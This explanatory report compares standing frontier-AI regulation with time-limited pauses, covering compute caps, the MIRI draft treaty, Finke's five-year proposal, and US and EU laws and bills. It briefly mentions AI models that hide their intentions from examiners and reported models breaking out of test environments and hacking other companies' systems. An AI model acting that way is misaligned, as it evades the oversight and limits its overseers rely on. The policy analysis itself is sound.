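# Governing Frontier AI: Standing Regulation Compared with Time-Limited Pauses and Periodic Review

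## What is being compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not yet released. A government that wants to restrict such models has two basic options. A standing regime consists of rules with no end date and an authority, also with no end date, that can tighten or relax them. A time-limited pause is a halt or cap on frontier development that ends on a set date unless someone extends it. Under either design, a review body (the people or institution that examines the evidence) will at some point have to advise or decide whether the restriction continues. The designs differ most clearly when that review is inconclusive, because a standing regime then stays in force while a time-limited pause expires.

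### Frontier models and training compute

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust step by step during training until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Drafters of laws and treaties often use it as a threshold because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

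*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a concrete example, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two 2025 models that anyone can download are somewhat above the upper limit. By the paper's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips, about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 running flat out would need about two years to reach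 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²². The cap on clusters therefore protects much better against large secret runs than against small ones.

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years under a fixed cap, a training run at the cap would match one that had needed 27 times as much compute at the start. A compute cap alone therefore slows AI progress but does not stop it, as Finke (2026) concedes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* about the kind of cap he assumes. For this reason, the MIRI researchers would also restrict research into more efficient methods.

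Legislators can also define the systems they want to regulate by the capabilities they fear, instead of by a proxy such as training compute. In a US bill of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). This definition is closer to the actual worry than a FLOP count, but inspectors cannot check it by examining chips, and it is not obvious how anyone would establish whether a model that does not exist yet would meet it.

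### The dangers

Finke asks that any decision to relax a restriction address three dangers: rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic developments in society. Other authors list much the same dangers.

Rogue AI, or loss of control, means a system that people can no longer correct or switch off and that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Scher and colleagues are concerned about this because a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and nobody can yet inspect the parameters and say with confidence how the model will act in a situation unlike those it trained on. Misuse means people using a working model to carry out large-scale cyberattacks or create new biological weapons. The societal dangers are sudden mass unemployment, a concentration of power in whoever controls the best systems, or a military advantage large enough to tempt a rival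 into striking first.

Opinions on the odds vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These answers are researchers' opinions, and nobody has a way to measure the risk itself.

These dangers call for different evidence, which matters a lot for the choice between the two designs. If researchers showed convincingly that a model does what its user asks, the fear of losing control would shrink, but a user who asks for a pathogen would be just as dangerous, and the threat to jobs would be unchanged. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every technical finding and still disagree about whether to lift a restriction. Finke expects this kind of disagreement between governments and their own expert advisers,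 who may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently.

### Where the dispute began

The public argument over a pause became prominent with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The letter, which has since gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also stressed that this was not a call to pause AI development in general.

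During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not explain what should happen if the time ran out before anyone had met that standard of proof. The words "at least" leave room for an extension, but the signatories did not name anyone to grant one. In the same letter they asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of compute, and a system of audits and certification, all of which would have to outlast any six-month pause. They were therefore asking for elements of both a time-limited pause and standing regulation.

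The gap became public that September, when Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate from October 2023, sorts the positions into five. The organisers found nobody to defend the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. One objection was that it would change nothing, because most people thought developers needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another was that it would create an overhang, a stock of unused chips, methods or data that builds up during a restriction. Chips would keep improving while training was paused, and developers would then make the missed progress in one jump, which is harder to test and correct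 than a series of small steps. A third objection was that a pause that bound only careful developers would let careless ones, or China, catch up.

The other positions each repaired some part of this:

- A "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study, and would last about as long as the lead over the nearest rival.
- A "regulatory" pause would last until a working regulator existed.
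- A total stop would suit anyone who expects AI systems to deceive regulators, or to be too dangerous even to test.
- The last group wanted no pause at all. Nora Belrose argued for this, predicting among other things that the decision to lift a pause would turn into a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research.

People also debated how long a pause should last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett judged an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one and probably harmful on balance. He pointed out that some past moratoria on technologies ended quickly while others became lasting laws, and he feared that campaigning for a generic pause would make a lasting one more likely. David Manheim took nearly the opposite view in *What's in a Pause?*. He dismissed a six-month voluntary halt as a distraction and called for an international body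 that could indefinitely ban dangerous kinds of model.

The participants were a narrow group. Nearly all of them already thought AI dangerous, and most posted an essay without replying to the others, so the debate is poor evidence of what the letter's other signatories wanted. It did show how much of the disagreement was over wording. Manheim later wrote, in remarks that *Pause For Thought* reproduces, that the terms had been misleading and that many opponents objected to something other than what supporters meant. He also concluded that most of the remaining differences were about predictions rather than values. If he is right, evidence could in principle settle many of them, and it matters who gathers that evidence and when.

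In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the institute's earlier letter, which called for a six-month pause, the statement set no end date.

### "Indefinite" and "temporary"

Some of the confusion comes from treating "indefinite" and "permanent" as the same. An indefinite restriction has no set end date, but most people who propose one expect it to end. Manheim expected experts to relax the rules for one kind of system after another as confidence grew. The MIRI draft has "unlimited duration", but its drafters describe the circumstances in which they would lift it. They also note that treaties of unlimited duration do end, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the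 Soviet Union signed in 1987 and the United States left in 2019. Sanders and Casar propose a stronger measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence, although a later Congress could repeal it like any other statute.

"Temporary" misleads in the other direction. The Sanders–Casar bill also contains a temporary pause on the most advanced AI development, to last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has established federal safety rules. The pause has no end date, so if the department took ten years to establish its rules, the pause would last ten years. It is better to class it as a standing restriction with a relaxation condition, meaning a stated condition that loosens or ends a restriction once someone has met it. An earlier draft bill by Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same form, but it would stop the construction of new data centres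 until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

### Four separate choices

Anyone drafting a restriction has to decide what it covers, how long it lasts, who reviews it and what happens if the people in charge disagree. These choices are largely independent of each other. For example, Finke borrows his compute cap from the MIRI researchers but gives it a five-year term, while their draft has no end date. An agreement with no end date can still be reviewed. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would meet every three years to assess how the agreement was working, which is more often than Finke's parties would face a decision. The table sets out five proposals.

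| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long | Who reviews | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Outside experts audit the safety protocols; no one has the task of reviewing the pause | Not specified |
| Manheim, *What's in a Pause?*, 2023 | Dangerous types of model | No end date; experts relax rules by domain | An international body, with AI safety experts taking part | Rules stay until a consensus forms |
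| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | No end date | Conference every three years; a council, at first the US and China, decides | No change, so the limits stay |
| Finke, 2026 | Training above a compute cap | Five years | A new organisation proposes relaxation conditions; the member states decide | States may agree on two more years, or terminate |
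| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence; the most advanced AI development | Ban permanent; pause until federal rules exist | A new federal department, with a board of expert advisers | Pause lasts until the department has rules |

The column on disagreement is important because it shows the default at expiry, or its equivalent where nothing expires, which determines who has to persuade whom. In the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can block a loosening of the limits by withholding consent. In Finke's scheme, on the most natural reading, a state that wants the limits gone after five years only has to refuse an extension. If the two governments disagreed, the same evidence could therefore leave the limits in place under the MIRI draft but end them under Finke's scheme.

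Reviewers also differ in whether they can only advise or have the power to decide. Finke's new organisation would propose conditions, which would take effect only if the states accepted them. He leaves the decision to governments because he expects some to believe in the danger more strongly than others, and he wants to avoid conditions that are too lax or too strict.

### The position in early December 2026

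No government appears to have a general pause on frontier AI development in force, but the idea has moved much closer to mainstream politics. In September, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down, while policymakers were still struggling to agree on a response. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Washington as of 4 December, none of them law. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, one would require approval before release, and another would allow officials to limit how fast capabilities grow. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Most proposals for restrictions with a fixed end date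 still come from researchers. They include Finke's and "Plan A", which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 once AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

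## Rules with no end date

In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim argued for a standing regime because AI was moving so fast that new developments would soon overtake any fixed policy. He said governments needed an institution that could keep making decisions, and needed to agree in advance that it would have to restrict dangerous developments. He left most of the details to negotiators, but his outline shows how a regime with no end date can refuse a system now and permit it later.

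### Sorting models by risk

Manheim wanted standards that would sort future models into three categories, much as the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI. Developers could deploy low-risk models freely, would need approval for high-risk ones and could not build models that posed an unacceptable risk. Existing systems could stay in use, and academics could go on studying them. As experts came to agree on safety, the institution would relax the bans for one type of system at a time. For example, experts might trust models that only read medical scans years before they trusted general-purpose agents, so hospitals could start using the scan readers while agents remained banned.

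The weak point is the evidence needed to lift a ban. Manheim admitted that it was unclear how a developer would show that a system is low-risk, and he did not explain who would choose the experts or how many would have to agree. Since a ban stays until they agree, these details would largely determine how long it lasts.

As a first step, he also proposed that each country pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. No such regulator existed, so the law would presumably have given governments and developers a strong reason to create one. The date in this plan starts the restriction instead of ending it. 2025 passed without such a regulator. The proposed threshold also shows how quickly a fixed limit can become outdated. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and by 2025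 there were about 30 such models, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft agreement.

### How a training run gets approved

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published that draft in November 2025, and it fills in much of what Manheim left open. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would control policy and the budget, with only the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body would report to the Council and employ the specialists. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them at any time.

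Suppose a company wants to train a new model with 10²³ FLOP. This falls between the draft's two thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴, so the run would go through these steps:

1. The company's government reports the run to the technical body before it starts, and hands over all the training code, supervised access to all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. Poor access to the data is enough reason to refuse the run.
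2. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only methods from a list of approved techniques. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.
3. During training, the technical body can monitor the run and ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe to continue.
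4. Afterwards, it can test the finished model. The results help it to judge whether the thresholds are still in the right place.

The list of approved techniques puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer cannot use a new training method at this scale until the technical body approves it, whereas most product regulation lets a firm use a new method until someone finds a problem. Under the draft, the parties also assume that a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what it intended.

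The draft would set a separate limit for existing models. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those copies. The draft would therefore let people keep using these models but prohibit further training of any one of them above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Without this lower limit, a developer could substantially improve a powerful old model while staying under 10²⁴ FLOP.

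The draft also restricts research. As MIRI explains, the technical body would monitor and review some work and prohibit other work. The restricted areas include more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or cut the compute they need. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, would stay legal. These restrictions might be the hardest part to administer, because some work that makes general-purpose models safer also makes them more capable, and officials would have to decide case by case whether to restrict it.

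### How the limits could change

Scher and colleagues give the parties several ways to adjust the rules, and these differ a lot in difficulty.

The easiest way to loosen the rules is an exemption. The Director-General can authorise activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. This comes closest to Manheim's relaxation by domain. The first real loosening would probably happen this way, because nobody would have to declare that the general danger was over.

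The technical body can also propose new thresholds or add methods to the approved list, again subject to a veto by either country. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can act alone to change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research, with immediate effect. It is hard to think of a case where waiting to *raise* a limit would create a security risk, so in practice this power would almost always tighten the rules. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so the most detailed draft of a standing regime contains a small time-limited restriction.

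More fundamental changes require an amendment. The Council circulates the text to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once every Council member agrees. Other states can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. They cannot ratify or reject the result. The Council initially has two members, so two governments could amend the agreement for every country that had joined it.

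All parties would also be invited to the review conference every three years, but the article that creates the conference gives it no power to change anything. The drafters modelled it on the conferences held every five years under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a treaty its members have never amended. The drafters chose a shorter interval because AI changes faster, and they concede that even three years may be too long.

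### Leaving the agreement

Under the MIRI draft, a party can withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms-control treaties often contain similar wording. The draft is unusual in requiring the departing state to help the others certify, during those twelve months, that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. The state must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council controls, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still face "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

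A state therefore cannot return to frontier development by withdrawing, whereas an expiry date would leave every state free to resume with its chips in place.

The rule may well fail against the countries that matter most. The drafters say that it goes further than anything they could readily find in earlier treaties, and they admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. A small state might give up its chips under pressure from both superpowers. But if the United States or China decided that its supreme interests required advanced AI, it would be very unlikely to start by shipping its chips abroad, and only the other superpower could try to force it to. As a possible remedy, the drafters suggest that each country could install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. For those two countries, the exit rule therefore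 depends mostly on deterrence.

### What would let development resume

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for as long as AI development remains catastrophically dangerous, potentially decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), with a record over several years of solving the problems it takes on;
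- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single, globally monitored project to carry out the development with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or international stability. The drafters present all of this as open to debate.

None of these conditions appears in the articles on amendment and duration. Under those articles, the United States and China could lift the restrictions before any of the conditions are met, or keep the restrictions after all of them are met. The list is a nonbinding description of how the drafters hope the two governments will use their discretion.

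The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, is shorter and stricter in form. It requires both scientific consensus and public support before the ban can be lifted. The ban would therefore stay if the public were enthusiastic but most scientists were unconvinced, or if scientists were satisfied but voters were afraid for their jobs. A survey can measure public support reasonably well, but nobody has defined how broad a scientific consensus must be or whose opinion counts towards it.

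The MIRI researchers present their draft as an example of how such a prohibition could work, but it matches the statement poorly on how the limits would be lifted. The Council that would lift them consists of governments, and the amendment article does not require those governments to consult scientists or the public. Someone who signed the statement because of its two conditions would have to trust the US and Chinese governments to apply them.

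Scher and colleagues set no end date because, they argue, nobody knows how hard alignment is. They grant that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but it might not be enough. Their agreement keeps a long halt possible even if leaders later decide that a shorter one will do. This argument would be strong if a halt were easy to end early, but under their own rules both superpowers would have to agree to end it.

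### Laws already on the books

The standing AI laws that legislatures have passed are much milder than either proposal, but some of them require scheduled reviews of the rules, which the proposals mostly lack.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act has no end date, but Article 112 requires regular reviews. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of prohibited uses of AI. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, proposing amendments where appropriate. If the Commission reports that a rule no longer serves its purpose, the rule stays in force until legislators change it.

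Article 97, by contrast, lets the Commission update certain parts of the Act on its own, including the compute threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, but only for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects.

Three American states have frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They mainly govern what developers must disclose and how they manage risk, and they do not limit what anyone may train.

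California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including what counts as a frontier model. This responds directly to the problem Manheim raised, but only the legislature can make the changes. Much also depends on how officials carry out the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

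New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

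The Illinois auditors will examine developers, while the European Commission has to review whether the EU's law itself still makes sense. With audits alone, a state could examine developers well for ten years under a definition of "frontier" that became obsolete after two.

### The bills in Congress

The 2026 proposals in Washington would go further, because they would give federal officials the power to stop a model.

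- **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including use by the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Officials could also require companies to keep the growth of capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a given level of human oversight. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.
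- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on 3 December, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would create a licensing system for advanced models, in which independent organisations do the testing.
- **FRONTIER Act.** The July version, H.R. 9925, would have required independent audits and "ongoing assessments", with duties that depended on the size of the developer, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Her version sets no binding federal safety standards.
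- **The Sanders–Casar bill.** Neither its ban on superintelligence nor its pause has an end date.

Hashim and colleagues mention no expiry date or renewal vote for any of the first three, though legislators could add one. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise flexibility in more general terms. Representative Sara Jacobs calls it "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). That probably means officials could revise the standards, as under the MIRI draft, not that the standards would lapse.

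The clearest end date in this group of bills applied to a limit on states rather than on AI developers. A draft that Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AI developers would have benefited from the override while it lasted. None of the three main bills would now override stronger state laws.

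The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act are both standing regimes, but they have different defaults, which may matter more to a developer than how long the rules last. The MONITOR Act keeps a new model off the market until someone approves it, while the FRONTIER Act lets a developer release it unless the government steps in. If the evidence about a model is unclear, the model stays off the market under the MONITOR Act but can probably be released under the FRONTIER Act.

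Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, reported in September that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to move. Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The bills have become more serious since then, but none has an easy path. If Congress needs a crisis to pass an AI law, it may need another to amend it. A standing statute could then stay in force long after the facts it was based on have changed.

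### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett objects that restrictions of this kind get worse the longer they last. He meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date, and in 2023 he estimated their probability at 10% to 50%. The MIRI draft would clearly qualify. A pause gives time for safety research and better policy, but he expected each additional year to help less than the one before, while several of the harms would grow.

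The largest of these problems is enforcement. Any country that broke the ban could become extremely rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined. Governments have not managed to stop tax havens, even though the reward for defecting there is far smaller. Cheating would also become cheaper over time. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and Barnett thought that even if a ban raised hardware costs by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms would cut the cost further. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could plausibly maintain a pause for more than a few decades, and that the distrust and corruption it created might persist after the pause ended.

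Barnett used a very rough estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to argue that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. If he is right, a cap at that level would not keep human-level AI out of reach for good, and the authorities would have to keep lowering it until it covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues expect the same unless governments also limit research. Barnett doubts that anyone could limit research without policing what people normally regard as free speech.

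Barnett also counted the benefits that a pause would postpone. Advanced AI might make people many times richer and speed up cures for diseases and ageing, and people who died during the pause would miss these benefits. A common reply, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that even a very long delay is worth it if it makes humanity slightly more likely to have a vast future in space. Barnett found this reply weak because it treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a long delay would not change what later generations value.

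Much of Barnett's case depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. He accepted that one would be worse than a police state, and said he would reconsider if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he found the arguments that one was likely too abstract, and noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand everyday morality about as well as an ordinary adult. This part of his argument is now weaker. Jacobs, in promoting the SAFE AI Act, cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Such incidents are evidence about how real systems behave, which Barnett had said was missing, though they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

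Manheim replied that Barnett was attacking something he had not proposed. Countries can ban nuclear bomb tests and still allow the laboratory work that leads to better power plants, he argued, and an AI regime could likewise hold back dangerous systems while permitting those that experts had come to trust. He did want permanent restrictions and oversight for any type of system that nobody could rigorously show to be safe. He thought the uncertainty about how long this would take was itself a reason to act. He considered it foolhardy not to build a stop button just because it might prove unnecessary, and he doubted that anyone could build one later, when it was needed.

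Barnett answered that he did not object to rules that prevent dangerous AI, "if we know how to do that". He was arguing against a moratorium in the usual sense, in which nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends. He also expected safety research to advance together with capabilities, so he preferred to debate how much developers should spend on each.

This narrows the disagreement largely to whether regulators can tell in advance which types of model are dangerous. If they can, Manheim's regime looks a lot like ordinary licensing, and Barnett was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful systems. If they can't, they will have to restrict nearly everything above some level of capability, and most of the costs Barnett describes would apply. The MIRI researchers are pessimistic about this. They would prefer to limit training by capability, but they think nobody can confidently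 predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### Entrenchment and concentrated power

Barnett also explained how a restriction might remain in place after the reasons for it had gone. If lifting it required proof of safety, he doubted that developers could provide that proof within decades, because a model might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Meanwhile, the overhang would grow, so ending the restriction would look more dangerous every year. People who wanted to protect jobs, or who liked things as they were, would then join its defenders. He compared this to nuclear power in the United States, where building a new plant is legal but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep raising their requirements. A licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's could gradually become a ban in the same way, without a vote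 in Congress.

Scher and colleagues see the difficulty of loosening the rules as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. But the rules would be just as hard to loosen if the danger passed, and this resilience would then become entrenchment.

A standing regime also gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. Under the MIRI draft, an American or Chinese inspector could refuse any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country, and the article on training does not require them to give a reason. An American inspector could therefore block a French company's project because it competed with an American one. States outside the agreement would have no right to AI chips. Governments would also track AI researchers, including where they work.

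The drafters acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse some of this. They argue that the alternative is worse, because on the present course a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, which might leave one to ten people in control of it. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is decades away, the world would live with the regime's concentrated power for all that time to avoid a concentration of private power that was not imminent.

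They suggest that multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. A Council of two members is hard to reconcile with multilateral control. The draft allows the Council to expand, and more members would make it harder for Washington and Beijing to run the agreement for their own benefit. But the Council decides by consensus, so each new member could also block any relaxation of the limits.

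## A pause with an end date

Under MIRI's consensus rule, either superpower could keep the limits in force by withholding its agreement. A fixed term removes that power, because the restriction ends on a known date unless those who want to extend it persuade the others. The final months of a pause therefore matter a lot, but researchers have given them little attention. In a paper for a workshop at a July 2026 machine learning conference, Finke observes that earlier work concentrated on the restrictions themselves. He adds that some people see the lack of agreement about how to end them as an obstacle to reaching any treaty.

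### The working parts

A time-limited pause has at least seven parts that its drafters need to settle. Finke gives an answer, sometimes a partial one, for each.

| Part | What the drafters must settle | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When the restriction begins to bind | When the agreement takes effect |
| Term | How long it lasts | Five years |
| Review | Who examines the evidence, and for what purpose | A new organisation drafts relaxation conditions |
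| Decision rule | Whose agreement counts | All the signatories, or possibly a named group of them |
| Default at expiry | What happens if they don't agree | Apparently, the agreement ends |
| Extension | How long, and how many times | Two years; he mentions no second extension |
| Early withdrawal | Who may leave, and how fast | Any signatory, after extraordinary events, on four months' notice |

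A fixed-term pause that begins years before dangerous models arrive spends its term blocking models that nobody needed to stop. People who conclude that it was pointless may then refuse another. To avoid this, Plan A proposes waiting to pause until AI reaches the level of top human experts, but someone would have to judge when that has happened.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that a few other states might still be able to build frontier AI, and that no signatory can remotely shut down another's data centres. The great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

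Suppose such an agreement took effect on 1 January 2028. The compute cap would apply at once, and the signatories would have until the end of 2032 to set up the new organisation and agree on the conditions it proposed. If they agreed, they would begin a second phase, raising the cap in steps as developers and governments met those conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the first phase to the end of 2034 or let the agreement lapse.

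The five-year limit therefore applies to the time for writing the conditions. Finke puts no end date on the second phase, so if negotiations succeed, the resulting restriction could last for decades. If they fail, the cap would end after five or seven years, however dangerous the models were. This is slightly perverse, because the signatories are most likely to fail when the science is unsettled, which is also when there is least reason to think that development has become safe.

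Finke defers the conditions because he doubts anyone could write accurate ones today. The idea comes from the ozone convention of 1985, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke wants the limits in place from the start and postpones only the rules for loosening them. A few years under the cap would also give the organisation data on how it affects safety research.

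The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The signatories would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one was 12 months. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outside state could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

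The clause makes the five-year commitment weaker than it sounds. Each government would decide for itself whether extraordinary events had occurred, and Finke accepts that signatories to past treaties have disagreed about this. A great power willing to damage its reputation would in effect be making a series of four-month commitments.

### Four criteria for ending a restriction

Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria:

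- *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether people have dealt with the risks. It has to hold up against companies that try to satisfy the wording without reducing the danger, and against anyone who wants to keep the cap after it has stopped being useful.
- *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition now holds, using evidence that all signatories trust.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom a government keeps to leave if its view of AI changes.
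- *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumption that the signatories expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. A government with strong fears will accept more intrusion, and one that expects large gains will care more about ending the cap at the right time. Less worried governments would presumably give sovereignty and precedent more weight.

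Finke then grades seven kinds of condition. The table lists them from most to least accurate, with the criteria in his order of importance:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
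| Global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgment, made without a scoring method, and they are not entirely consistent. For example, Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in the table.

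A fixed time limit gets a high grade for verifiability because it depends only on the date, which anyone can check without inspecting a laboratory. That also makes its accuracy low, since the date doesn't depend on anything that happens in AI. A five-year cap would stay for three more years if researchers solved the main safety problems in year two, and it would end after year five even if they had solved none of them.

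Finke points out that developers who are confident an agreement to pause will lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome, including lobbyists, will know exactly when to put pressure on governments. He still sees a place for a time limit as a stopgap while people work out something better.

The other rows show why he doesn't pick a more accurate condition. *Progress in preparedness*, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only one graded high for accuracy. But measuring it is an open problem, so its medium grade for verifiability seems too high.

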